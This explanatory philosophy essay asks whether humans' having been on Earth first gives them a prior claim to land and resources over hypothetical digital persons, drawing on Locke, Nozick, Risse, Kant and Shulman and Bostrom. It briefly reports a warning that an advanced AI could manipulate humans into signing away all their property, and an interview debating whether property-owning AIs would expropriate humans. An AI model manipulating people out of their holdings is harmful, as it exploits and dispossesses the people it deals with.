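# Does Being Here First Give Humans a Prior Claim to the Earth over Digital Persons?

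## What does it mean to say that humans were on Earth first?

Human priority is the claim that humans have a stronger right to the Earth's land and resources than digital persons would have, because humans were here before them. A digital person is a conscious, reasoning mind that runs on computer hardware and has the same moral status as a human being. Nobody has shown that any exist today. If they come to exist and outnumber humans, the two groups will need to decide who may live where, who makes the law there, and who gets the energy, minerals and building sites that both want. Humans could then make the obvious argument that they were here first. Philosophers and courts have argued for centuries about whether being first gives anyone a right to land, though almost always with human latecomers in mind.

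Writers on the subject more often use the broader term "digital mind". Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose psychological states come from an inorganic computer rather than a brain made of neurons. By "conscious" they mean that there is something it is like to be that individual. There is something it is like to have a pain in the foot, for example, but nothing it is like to be in dreamless sleep. A program with the inner life of a mouse would be a digital mind, but a digital person also reasons, makes plans and can hold others to what they owe it.

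Digital minds may never exist. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

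Digital persons could hardly have a competing claim to the Earth if they were mere tools, so we will assume that they have full moral status. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose two relevant principles in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, their moral status does not differ because of what they are made of or because of how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman do not discuss when beings arrived, but it would be odd to accept both principles and still hold that a mind counts for less because it came into existence later.

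However, equal status does not settle who gets the land. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two beings can have the same status and still have a claim to different treatment. For example, a doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients, and a parent may put her own child ahead of a stranger's. Similarly, a human can grant that a digital person matters as much as she does and still claim a house as hers. The form of human priority worth testing is a claim about who is entitled to what, and it does not imply that humans are worth more.

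Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, would count a wider class of beings as persons. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form a conception of a good life. They argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything, although they think no current system does. They also think it would be a mistake to give such machines exactly the same rights as humans, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they cooperate. Most of what follows would apply to their artificial persons too, but assuming that digital persons are conscious removes one source of doubt about whether they have claims at all.

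### Why there might not be enough to go round

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons why digital persons would compete with humans for land, even though computers take up little room. The most important is probably the speed of copying. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly, and anyone whose digital workers earn more than their hardware costs has a reason to buy more hardware. A digital population could grow as much in part of one human lifetime as human populations grow over centuries. If producers keep making minds until each new one earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards the subsistence level of a machine, and natural resources become the limit on further growth.

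A human may not be able to live on a machine's subsistence wage, so humans could be priced out of food, energy and housing without any digital person stealing anything. Humans who own land might do well, since rents would presumably rise. Those with only their labour to sell would be in serious trouble, which is one reason to ask whether humans have claims that do not depend on what each of them owns.

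Digital persons would also need less energy to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life from the same energy. The figures are only an illustration, but they show how a rule of sending scarce resources wherever they do the most good would work against humans. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Its designers might also free it from the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures.

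Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to give super-beneficiaries everything and die out once they themselves are no longer useful.

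Few people accept that view, but ordinary egalitarian commitments lead to the same difficulty. If a state pays every person the same universal basic income, the payment has to shrink as digital persons multiply, and it falls below what a human needs to survive long before it falls below what a digital person needs. If the state instead pays according to benefit, most of the money goes to digital persons, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day keeps a digital person alive for a year.

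Most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that super-beneficiaries, defined as minds with more than a thousand times the welfare capacity of a human, would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. Under Shulman and Bostrom's definition, though, an unremarkable mind that merely needs few resources could also qualify. Assuming that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 and comes from machine learning, the participants' median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its arrival. The case to consider is therefore a very large population of fairly ordinary digital persons, each with a claim about as strong as a human's.

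### Owning land, governing it, and having a share

People who say that the Earth is "ours" may mean at least three things. They may mean ownership, the right to use a piece of land, keep others off it and sell it. They may mean territorial jurisdiction, the right to make and enforce law over a place. A farmer in France owns her field, but the French state governs it, and the field would still be part of France if she sold it to a foreigner. Or they may mean a share of natural resources, which need not be tied to a particular place. For example, a citizen who receives a yearly payment from a state oil fund has a share in the oil without owning a well.

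Being first could support one kind of claim without supporting the others. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars*, Bruhns and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose a rule like this for settling Mars. The first party to occupy a limited plot would get exclusive economic rights within it but not sovereignty, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim over other planets. Arriving first would give settlers something close to ownership, but someone else would have to supply the law.

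Humans could be badly hurt if they owned land on Earth but did not control its government. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital persons made up an enormous majority of voters, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over the system of property. The legislature might then be able to tax away land that humans legally owned.

*Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) describes how natural resources can be held privately, with rights to acquire them and leave them to heirs, or socially, with everyone having an equal right to take part in controlling them. Private holdings can stay in human families however many digital persons there are, but if control is social and equal, the human share shrinks with every new copy of a digital person.

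### Three claims of rising strength

Humans could cite being here first to support demands of very different sizes, and an argument that justifies a small demand may not support a large one at all.

**The home claim** is that humans may keep their homes and what they need to live. Digital persons may own and govern the rest of the world, so long as they do not push humans out of their homes or price them out of food, water and energy. The claim has to cover tenants and people without savings, who need its protection most, as well as owners.

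**The territory claim** is that humans may keep territory closed to digital persons. This requires jurisdiction as well as ownership, because a human landowner could otherwise sell to a digital buyer. It is also unclear what closing a territory would involve, since a mind on a server in one country can talk, trade and operate machines in another. Presumably a closed territory would at least refuse to host the hardware on which digital persons run. Enforcing that would require inspecting computers, and Bostrom and Shulman already think that a society with digital minds must be able to monitor privately owned machines to protect the minds inside them.

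**The share claim** is that humans may permanently hold a fixed share of all resources, including those that nobody has yet claimed. The share stays the same size however many digital persons come into existence. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a scenario that is similar in form. In that scenario, people hold permanent, tradable rights over whole galaxies, and wealth from before human-level AI ends up deciding who owns most of them. The essay objects that resources on this scale extend life, so someone with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one particular decade.

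The essay concerns inequality among humans, but the objection easily extends to digital persons. One created after the division would start with no galaxy and could do nothing about it. Such titles also might not survive. Another essay, *On Owning Galaxies*, warns that an advanced AI could get humans to sign away all their property in a legally binding way. That may well be right, but human priority is a claim about entitlement, and a person can be entitled to something she is unable to keep.

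### What "first" adds

The phrase "we were here first" can express either of two principles, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished in his work on indigenous peoples. First occupancy gives title to whoever first took unoccupied land, so the whole history of a holding matters. Prior occupancy requires only that newcomers not disturb a settled pattern of possession, however it arose, so it can protect people whose ancestors took the land from somebody else.

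Both principles depend on who arrived first, and they are easy to confuse with reasons that do not. Suppose that digital persons settle a crater on Mars in 2100, human settlers land beside them in 2130, and the two groups quarrel over the ice in the crater. The humans can say that they are more vulnerable, since they will die without the ice while the digital persons could move to other hardware. They can also appeal to people on Earth as fellow humans, and they can tell the digital persons that humans made them. These reasons apply on Mars just as they would on Earth. But the humans cannot say that they were there first, because the digital persons were. Anyone who relies on priority to keep the Earth for humans has to accept that it counts in favor of the digital persons in the crater.

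The reasons that still apply in the Mars case could each justify some protection for humans, regardless of who came first. Shulman and Bostrom compare special provision for humans with the widely accepted support for elderly and disabled people, whose needs cost more to meet. Greater need is probably the most secure basis for something like the home claim, but digital persons can have it too. A digital person whose owner can secretly copy, imprison or delete her is about as vulnerable as anyone could be.

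Humans might favour their own kind over digital minds much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom take this parallel seriously, but they also ask whether such favouritism would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. The fact that humans made digital minds may even count against a human claim to priority. According to Bostrom and Shulman, whoever creates an AI with moral status has an obligation to consider its welfare, and a parent has a reason not to harm her child beyond the reasons she has not to harm anyone.

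### Who has made the argument

The argument from first occupancy seems to have no well-known defender in the debate about digital minds. People who raise the idea tend to doubt it. A commenter on LessWrong, writing below the post *Biological Superintelligence*, imagines a future full of cheap and more capable minds and asks: "What entitles me to resources simply for having been here first?" He has no answer and suspects that there is none. Legal writing on AI does use the doctrine of first possession, which awards an unowned thing to the first person to take control of it, but for a different purpose. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers who should own an AI that has slipped out of everyone's control, and treats the AI like a wild animal that a hunter might capture.

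Several authors do defend human holdings, on other grounds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that preserving the property rights and some of the social privileges of human "incumbents" would be a wise compromise between parties who are unsure of the moral truth and want to avoid a fight. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes a different argument in an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He says the other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up everything in Alaska, and one reason they do not is that every owner would then fear being next. He expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about taking it from humans.

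The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubts this, because productive AIs could cut out the humans who produce nothing and still feel safe themselves. Assadi replies that those AIs will eventually become obsolete too, so they will not want a rule that lets others take from the useless. Whether or not Assadi is right, the argument protects anyone who holds property at the time, so a digital person who bought a house last week would be as safe as a family that has farmed the same valley for four hundred years.

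Assadi's proposal also requires that digital persons be able to own things. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would likewise let AIs hold property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides have a better option than conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* makes a similar case for the rights of "digital people" but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power. Digital persons with such rights could buy land from willing humans, and having been here first would give the sellers no grounds for complaint.

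The argument from being first therefore has to be reconstructed from older writing on property and territory, none of which addresses digital minds. A reasonable version has four steps. The Earth belonged to nobody when humans spread across it. They took possession of it without displacing anyone who had a claim. Taking possession this way gives a title that holds against people who arrive later, including people the first takers create. That title has passed to the humans alive now. Critics have disputed each step in cases where all the parties were human.

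## Can humanity as a whole be the Earth's first occupant?

The four steps all refer to humans taking possession of the Earth, as if humanity had done so together. Writers on first occupancy almost always had a smaller claimant in mind, such as a farmer who fences a valley or a people that settles an island. In those cases, we can identify who took what. The argument for human priority needs humanity as a whole to be the claimant, because it is meant to protect all humans, including those who own nothing and whose ancestors took nothing. But it is doubtful that a species can take possession of anything.

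In a 2005 essay, excerpted in the Samizdata blog post *Ownership and the universe*, the philosopher Edward Feser argues against the view that everyone owns the world together. He points out that particular people, rather than humanity, discover Antarctica or fly to the Moon, with help from other particular people. If Smith is the first to reach a distant island and builds a hut there, it at least makes sense for him to claim it. It is much harder to see how Smith's hut could give the island to Jones, who lives thousands of miles away and has never met him. Feser does not discuss digital minds, but his point extends to a title that humanity might assert against them. The people who first walked into Australia did not make it the property of people in Africa by doing so.

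Groups can take land through people they authorize. A ship's captain, for example, can claim a harbour for a state because the state authorized him to do so. Humanity has never had a government that could authorize anyone to claim land for it. The closest thing to a claim on behalf of the whole species may be the Apollo 11 landing, whose crew left a plaque on the Moon with the words "We came in peace for all mankind", but hardly anyone thinks this made the Moon human property.

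A defender of human priority can reply that humanity did not need to act as a whole, because individuals and peoples took particular places and their titles together cover most of the habitable land. This is probably the best version of the claim, but it supports less than a single title held by the species would. Each owner can sell to a digital buyer, so separate titles cannot guarantee that a territory stays closed to digital persons or that humans keep a fixed share of resources forever. A human tenant who owns no land also has no stronger claim than a digital person who came into existence yesterday, since neither has a title.

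Much of the planet is also unoccupied. Feser's examples of things that nobody has ever affected include a cubic foot of lava a mile underground and a pebble on the asteroid Eros. Even if humans have affected the whole surface of the Earth by warming it, they have not thereby taken control of it. If affecting a thing were enough, a factory owner would acquire every field that his smoke drifted over. A rule that people own whatever they can reach would not help either, because digital persons need no air or food and might reach the deep seabed and the asteroids more easily than humans can. First occupancy therefore gives almost no support to the share claim, which covers resources that nobody has yet taken.

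Conquest raises a further problem. First occupancy depends on the whole history of a holding, and humans hold much of what they have because some of them drove out others. Conquest may seem not to matter for the species as a whole, because humans held the land throughout, however often it changed hands. (The discussion of indigenous peoples covers how hard it is to trace which human group came first.)

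Someone defending humanity's prior claim has to show that humanity owned the Earth as a family might own a house. The fact that only humans have fought over it does not show this. A family whose members have stolen the same house from one another for generations may tell a stranger that it has always been in the family. That is a good answer if the family owned the house, but if one brother owned it and another stole it, being a relative does not improve the thief's title. Prior occupancy could still protect the people now living in each place, but it would not give the species a title.

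### If the Earth was everyone's from the start

An older idea avoids these problems: the Earth belonged to everyone before anybody took any of it. If so, humanity never had to act as one body to acquire it, its claim covers land that nobody has touched, and conquest only transfers land among people who already had a claim to it. Mathias Risse, in *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration*, describes this as the pivotal thought of 17th-century political philosophy, at a time when European colonialism was raising global questions. Grotius, Hobbes and Locke all had views on it, drawing mainly on the book of Genesis, in which God gives the Earth to mankind. A secular version needs some other justification, which may or may not cover digital persons.

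Some philosophers deny that the Earth originally had any owner. The libertarian Eric Mack argues in *Natural Rights and Natural Stuff*, an essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that when Locke called the Earth common, he meant little more than that no part of it belonged to anyone in particular. Mack quotes Grotius, who wrote that what nobody has yet occupied "belongs to no one and is open equally to all". Mack puts the burden of proof on anyone who asserts an original right to the Earth. Most people feel strongly that killing or enslaving someone wrongs that person, but he sees no comparable conviction that everyone has an equal right to raw land.

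Mack also considers the philosopher Hillel Steiner's argument that nobody can rightfully acquire a thing without already having a title to it. Steiner concluded that if anyone ever acquired anything justly, people must have started with equal titles. Mack finds the premise highly implausible. A defender of first occupancy has to reject it too, because if it were true, arriving first could not by itself have given anyone a title.

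On Mack's view, a digital person could not demand an equal share of the land merely because she exists, so individual humans who own land would do fairly well. But Mack derives the right to acquire unowned things from each individual's claim to live his own life in his own way. He is writing about humans, but a digital person also has a life to live, so she could presumably claim an unowned stretch of seabed on the same terms as a human, and the human species would have no prior title to stop her.

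A second view is joint ownership, under which all persons are equal shareholders in the whole Earth and control it together. The 19th-century philosopher Herbert Spencer favoured something like this, because if private owners held all the land, everyone else could live on Earth only by their permission. A digital person who came into existence on a planet that humans owned outright would be in that position. Lysander Spooner, an American libertarian of the same period, replied that a society that owned all the land could withhold it just as private owners could. Mack adds that a single owner could charge rents that take nearly everything its tenants earn. It could also make political support a condition of the lease.

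In a world with digital persons, joint ownership would threaten whoever lacks control. That would be digital persons if they had no shares, and humans if digital persons had equal shares and outnumbered them. Joint ownership therefore protects human homes only if humans have some independent reason to keep digital persons from becoming shareholders.

### Risse's common ownership

Risse defends a weaker form of collective ownership at length in his 2012 book *On Global Justice*. He compares it to rights over a village common. A villager may graze her cow there without asking the others, but she may not keep them off. Each human is similarly entitled to an equal opportunity to use the Earth's resources to meet her needs. Risse says this ownership can be thought of in practice as a trusteeship across generations, and he does not mean ownership in the civil-law sense. On his view, states and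 private property are permissible provided that everyone can either use the Earth's resources to satisfy basic needs or live under a property system that gives them that opportunity.

Risse argues that whatever entitlement humans have to the Earth, they have equally, because they all need its resources and spaces for everything they do, and nobody made those resources or spaces. No human in any place or period had a larger part than another in making the planet, so arriving earlier doesn't give anyone a stronger claim. Someone alive in 2100 has as good a claim as the first person to set foot in Europe.

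Both facts seem to hold for digital persons. They need energy, materials and somewhere to put their hardware, and, like humans, they did not create the planet. If, as assumed, they have equal moral status, there is no obvious reason to treat their needs as a lesser kind of claim. Humans made the computers that digital persons run on, but that might at most support a claim to the computers, and Risse's argument concerns what nobody made.

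The best reason to treat humans and digital persons differently is that digital persons may not need the Earth. They could run on the Moon, while humans will need the Earth's air, water and soil for the foreseeable future. This would support giving humans some priority in places where they can live. But the argument rests on need, so it would apply equally if digital persons had been here first.

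Risse does limit collective ownership to humans, but he says it divides only what humans are entitled to after allowing for the claims of animals and the environment. He adds this limit to avoid what he calls human chauvinism, so it should not be read as ranking humans above everything else. If digital persons were outside the arrangement, as animals are, humans would have to allow for their claims before dividing what was left. So whether digital persons are inside or outside the arrangement, the theory gives humans no priority over them.

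Risse's treatment of immigration suggests how this could work. He imagines that a disease kills all but a few people in the United States, while poverty and oppression have ended everywhere else. The survivors have the technology to keep migrants out, but Risse thinks they would still be wrong to do so, because they would be occupying a disproportionate share of the Earth. In general, a population underuses its territory, and should admit more people, if the value per person of what it occupies is above the world average. *On Global Justice* thus applies to jurisdiction as well as private ownership. As *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014) explains, a state's claims to govern territory and exclude outsiders are also claims to control scarce goods, and they need a justification that all the co-owners could accept.

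If humans made up 1% of all persons and closed a third of the world's land to everyone else, each human would have about 33 times the average amount of land, which looks like gross underuse. But a human needs far more than a digital person. If one human needed as much as a hundred digital persons, humans would account for about half of all the need. Dividing land by need could therefore leave humans with a great deal of it, although their share would shrink as the digital population grew. Measuring this would be very difficult. Risse says no good measure yet exists of what a territory is worth for human purposes. A sunny desert could also be worth far more to digital persons than to humans. Risse also denies that outsiders may seize land from a country that underuses it. If Canada refused to admit its share of migrants, the United States could press it to change but could not annex it.

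Risse (2023), in *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, comes close to asking whether machines would co-own the Earth, but does not ask it. He uses Grotius's argument that nobody may own the high seas to argue that the data patterns people generate collectively should be under collective control. In a chapter on the moral status of machines, he warns against "carbon chauvinism", which would deny a conscious machine moral status because of the material it is made of. If machines turn out to be intelligent, self-conscious and rational, and nothing else singles humans out, he thinks they should be full members of the political domain.

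Risse could consistently deny that digital persons share in the collective ownership of the Earth. Collective ownership is one of five grounds of justice in his theory, alongside common humanity, shared citizenship, the global order and world trade, and a being could fall under some grounds and not others. But he would need to explain why digital persons fall outside this one, since they, like humans, need the Earth's resources and did not make them.

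### Kant's community of the land

Immanuel Kant also wrote of an original common possession of the Earth, but he probably meant something different. Huber argues in *Original Common Possession of the Earth* that Kant's idea is neither an early form of ownership nor a standard for dividing up the world. Kant starts from the fact that people have bodies and share a limited surface, so one person's choice of where to be limits everyone else's. He calls this possession "disjunctive", a term from logic for alternatives that exclude one another and together make up a whole. If one person occupies a spot, nobody else can, and all the spots are parts of one surface that the inhabitants have to share.

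*The Concept of "Original Common Possession" in Kant's Doctrine of Property* emphasizes that Kant took the idea of this community from the natural law tradition and turned it into what he called a "practical rational concept", which sets out the principle on which people can rightfully use places on the Earth. He did not think the community had existed at some time in the past. It has no founding date, so no group can have joined it first.

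Being early does matter at a later stage of Kant's theory. Whoever first takes control of a piece of land can acquire it, but the title remains provisional until people live under shared laws, and ultimately until those laws extend to the whole human race. Kant had only humans in mind. If digital persons also belong to the community, their appearance would presumably make human titles provisional again until both groups shared a legal order.

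According to *Common Possession of the Earth and Cosmopolitan Right*, Kant based both a state's permission to control its territory and an involuntary visitor's right to enter it on the original community. A state that refuses a castaway the space he needs to survive therefore contradicts the justification for its own borders.

Whether digital persons belong to Kant's community depends on whether they are embodied in the relevant sense. Their hardware takes up space, uses power and gives off heat, and whoever controls it can stop them from acting, so they and humans can get in each other's way. But a castaway has only one body, so turning him away leaves him in the sea, while a digital person whom a country refuses to host may still be running somewhere else. Refusing her would resemble turning away the castaway only if she had nowhere else to run, for example because the last computer that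 stored her was about to shut down.

### Animals and earlier humans

Humans were not the first animals on Earth, and *Homo sapiens* was not the first human species. It appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, when *Homo erectus* had already lived in Asia for more than a million years. Neanderthals were already in Europe when *Homo sapiens* settled there, and the Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years.

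The argument that humans have a prior claim to the Earth because they were here first faces a dilemma. If being first gives any creature a title, then the Earth belonged to other animals before humans displaced them. If being first counts only among persons, then the argument's defenders have conceded that someone qualifies to hold a title by being a person rather than by being human, so digital persons can hold one too.

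Neanderthals make the first half of the dilemma harder to avoid. They made tools, buried some of their dead and had children with *Homo sapiens*, so it is hard to deny that they were persons. If they were, Europe was already occupied when *Homo sapiens* arrived. A defender can answer that Neanderthals were humans too, and that many living people are partly descended from them. But then the claim belongs to a group wider than one species, and the defender must explain why that group includes Neanderthals but not digital persons. Shared ancestry is a possible reason, but it has nothing to do with who arrived first.

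Several philosophers have argued that other animals have claims to the places where they live. Milburn (2022), in *Animal property rights*, names the philosopher John Hadley as the most important proponent of the view that wild animals own the spaces they inhabit and use. Hadley and the political theorist Steve Cooke both base these rights on animals' interest in using their territory, and Cooke adds rights of sovereignty. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals are sovereign over their own spaces, which is closer to territorial jurisdiction than to ownership. They argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in. Kianpour, in *Cetacean Property*, draws on Hegel to argue that dolphins own their ocean habitats.

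Milburn's earlier *Nonhuman animals as property holders* (2017) argues from labour that animals can own property. If humans come to own things by working on them, as Locke held, it is hard to see why a beaver should not own the dam it builds. One objection is that animals act from instinct and cannot choose to do otherwise. Milburn accepts this for ants but not for beavers, citing reports by animal behaviour researchers that beavers seem to plan their burrows and once repaired a dam after vandals damaged it in an unfamiliar way.

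Milburn also thinks that territorial rights based on labour would protect animals better than rights based on interests alone. A developer could defeat a right that rests only on an animal's interest in its territory by killing the animal, since a dead animal has no interests. Milburn does not endorse Locke's theory, but he concludes that anyone who accepts it has no good reason to leave animals out.

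These authors mostly do not argue that animals have rights because they were here first. Hadley rejects first occupancy as a basis for animal property because he thinks it is too tied to ideas about persons. So the animal objection requires a defender of human priority to explain why coming first counts for humans but not for bears, without showing that bears own the forest.

The most promising explanation is that only an agent who can recognize a title can hold one. Property is a relation between people who can claim things and respect each other's claims. A bear will defend its own territory, but it does not accept that a smaller bear's territory is out of bounds. In *Of Animals, Robots and Men*, Marx and Tiefensee (2015) make a related objection to *Zoopolis*. They think that regarding domesticated animals as citizens misinterprets their moral qualities and may lead people to treat them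 unjustly.

The usual counterexample is an infant, who can own a house without understanding what ownership is. Milburn notes that some legal systems and theorists accept such owners, but he does not rely on the point because a critic could say that they are mistaken. A better reply for the defender is that an infant can hold a title but cannot acquire one by taking possession. She gets the house by gift or inheritance, and a guardian looks after it. First occupancy is a way of taking possession, so it could require an ability to understand titles even if inheritance does not. Animals might then have a right to their habitats on other grounds without having been first occupants.

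This reply also implies that if the earliest humans had no notion of title, they acquired nothing by living somewhere, however early they came. First occupancy would begin only when people started to make and respect claims to land, and by then the claimants were particular groups, each with its own territory. Digital persons can understand titles from the moment they exist, so requiring a notion of title cannot exclude them either.

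However, the second half of the dilemma is weaker than it may seem. Someone can hold that only persons acquire titles and that among persons the earlier one wins, which would put humans before digital persons without any appeal to biology. They could even admit that animals have an earlier claim, and rank animals ahead of humans and humans ahead of digital persons. Both positions are coherent. But anyone who relies on the second against digital persons would have to honour it toward animals too, and return a good deal of land to them. The first avoids that consequence, but it needs a reason why personhood should matter to ownership. The obvious reason is that persons have plans and need secure places to carry them out, and digital persons have that need too, even if they arrive last.

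## Does working the land first make it human property?

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people come to own land by working it. On this view, a farmer owns her field because she cleared and ploughed it. Arriving early helps her only because she could not have claimed a field someone already owned. Jeremy Waldron, writing in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2003), points out that under first occupancy, by contrast, almost any use of land counts, including hunting and recreation. Because Locke thought labour mattered morally in its own right, humans who rely on him can point to what they have done to the Earth as well as to how long they have been on it.

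### How labour makes property

Like other writers of his century, Locke starts from the premise that God gave the Earth to mankind. He supports it with scripture and with an argument from natural reason that people, once born, have a right to preserve themselves, and so to food, drink and whatever else they need to live. The scripture he cites refers to "the Children of Men", which may not include digital persons. The argument from reason extends to them more easily, since they also need resources to keep existing.

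If the world belongs to everyone, we need to explain why any one person may take an apple and eat it. Locke argues that each person owns himself and therefore owns his labour. On his account, a person who takes something out of its natural state mixes his labour with it, so it now contains something of his and other people lose their right to it. This is Locke's account of appropriation, the act by which something unowned or common becomes someone's property. He adds the condition, now known as the proviso, that the taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

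Locke begins with a man who gathers acorns in a wood and eats them. Everyone agrees the food is his by the time he has digested it, so Locke asks when it became his. If picking up the acorns did not make them his, boiling them or carrying them home could not have either. The man could not have needed everyone's permission either, because he would have starved waiting for it. Locke then applies the same rule to land. A man owns as much as he tills, plants and improves, provided he can use what it produces.

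Locke does not let people keep what they waste. Someone who gathers more fruit than he can use before it rots has taken other people's share. Likewise, if a man fences a meadow and lets the grass rot on the ground, anyone else may take the meadow. Money loosens this limit, because gold does not rot. A farmer can work more land than his family needs, sell the surplus and keep the coins for as long as he likes. Locke thinks people have tacitly agreed to the resulting unequal holdings by using money.

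Locke also believed that holdings would stay small before money came into use, because one man can work only so much land and consume only so much of its produce. This was reasonable for human farmers, but a digital person who made a million copies of herself could work a continent, and the copies could use everything it yielded. A human who employed a million digital workers could also work a continent, and could sell what he did not need.

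### What humans can claim by labour

The strongest Lockean case for humans concerns places that would be worth little if nobody had worked on them. Much of the Netherlands was under water until people built dykes and pumped it dry. Locke estimates that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of the things we use, and on a stricter count for ninety-nine hundredths. To explain the higher figure, he lists the people whose work goes into a loaf of bread, including those who trained the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the mill, as well as the ploughman and the baker. A similar list for Rotterdam or Tokyo would be much longer.

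Suppose a digital person demands an equal share of a Dutch farm, arguing that the Earth belongs to everyone. The farmer can reply that the demand is mostly for dykes, drainage and centuries of care for the soil, and only slightly for the Earth. Locke wrote that someone who wanted land others had improved, when he could have had equally good land, "desired the benefit of another's Pains". The title belongs to whoever did the work and then to whoever bought or inherited the land from them.

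Locke's labor argument supports a much weaker human claim outside farms and cities. Most deserts have never been farmed. Locke calls the ocean "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind", and a fisherman owns the fish he has caught but not the sea. Locke also says that ore belongs to whoever digs it up. He does write that land "takes in and carries with it all the rest", but he means the plants and animals that live on it, and it would be a stretch to include copper a mile under a wheat field.

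Digital persons would probably want a lot of sunlight. Adnan Alabbar and Walter Block, in *Some General Remarks on Private Property*, follow the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard in holding that nobody owns things as abundant as air and sunlight. But they add that a thing stops being abundant once people no longer regard it as practically unlimited. If a digital population wanted most of the sunlight that falls on the Sahara, that sunlight would become scarce. Its first user would be whoever covered the sand with solar panels, so humans would have no head start in claiming it.

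Even where people have worked the land, it is hard to say how much of it their labour makes theirs. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He adds that someone who fences a territory would presumably own only the fence and the ground beneath it. The philosopher A. John Simmons raised the same problem about a cornfield, where the farmer never touches the soil between the furrows.

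In his essay *John Locke*, George H. Smith replies that Locke did not expect labour to fix exact boundaries. Labour gives someone a claim, and communities then settle its limits by agreement. This seems the right reading of Locke and a sensible way for a village to divide its land. However, digital persons took no part in the agreements that fixed the borders of Brazil or decided whether a farmer owns the oil under her land. If human ownership of unworked ground rests on agreements among humans, humans still have to explain why those agreements bind anyone else.

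### Tomato juice in the sea

Nozick's best-known objection is to the idea that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. If he pours a can of his tomato juice into the sea, and the juice spreads evenly through the water, he has mixed something he owns with something he does not. Nobody would say that he now owns the sea, and he seems to have wasted his juice. So it is unclear why someone who mixes his labour with a field should gain the field instead of losing the labour.

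George Smith thinks the tomato juice example is sophistry, because tomato juice is not labour and Locke held that people can exercise their right to preserve themselves only by labouring. Locke's point explains why labour should give people some claim to what they need. But a farmer could preserve herself with a right to this year's harvest, or a right to use the field for her lifetime. A permanent title that she can leave to her children, and that they can hold against everyone who comes into existence later, needs a further argument.

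A more common reply to Nozick's tomato juice example is that labour usually improves things. The farmer has made the field more valuable, so it seems fair that she should own the value she created. Nozick asks why she should then own the whole field instead of only the added value. He says nobody has devised a workable system of property in added value, and he expects any such system to face objections like those that defeated Henry George, the 19th-century economist who wanted to tax away the rental value of unimproved land.

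In a world crowded with digital persons, labour would account for a much smaller share of land's value. Suppose a farm is worth $1 million, of which $900,000 comes from the drainage, buildings and soil that the farmer's family has improved. The family's labour then accounts for 90% of the value, which is Locke's more cautious figure. If digital persons who want the site for computers bid its price up to $10 million, the improvements are still worth at most $900,000, or 9% of the price. The rest comes from other people wanting the site. If the family is entitled to the value it created, it can demand payment for the barn and the drains, but it has no obvious claim to the other $9.1 million.

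Nozick also wonders whether labour might earn property because it is unpleasant. If so, people who made things without effort, as the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* trail flowers behind them, would have a weaker claim to what they made. Humans could use this argument against digital workers, who might have been designed never to get tired or bored. But it would also give a human who loves gardening a weaker claim to her vegetables than a neighbour who hates gardening has to his, which is hard to believe.

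### Who owns what digital workers make

Locke lists "the Turfs my Servant has cut" among the things that become his property, along with the grass that his horse has bitten. Turfs are slabs of earth and grass that people cut for fuel. The servant did the cutting, but he had presumably sold his labour for wages, so Locke counts the labour as the master's. If this is right, a human who hires ten thousand digital persons to mine an unclaimed seabed owns everything they bring up. Human owners might gain a great deal in this way, even if no human did any of the work.

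The result depends on the digital workers being servants rather than horses. On Locke's view, a horse has no title to its labour. But if digital persons have the moral status of human persons, each owns herself, and a company that runs her without her agreement is taking her labour. The same is true if she signs a contract because the company will delete her if she refuses. In either case, Locke's premises seem to give her a claim to whatever she made from unowned materials.

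The company might argue that it owns the worker's labour because its engineers' labour made her, but this cannot be right if Locke's theory is to work for humans. Parents put much labour into making and raising a child. If that made them the owners of everything the child later produced, nobody with parents, including the company's engineers, would own anything.

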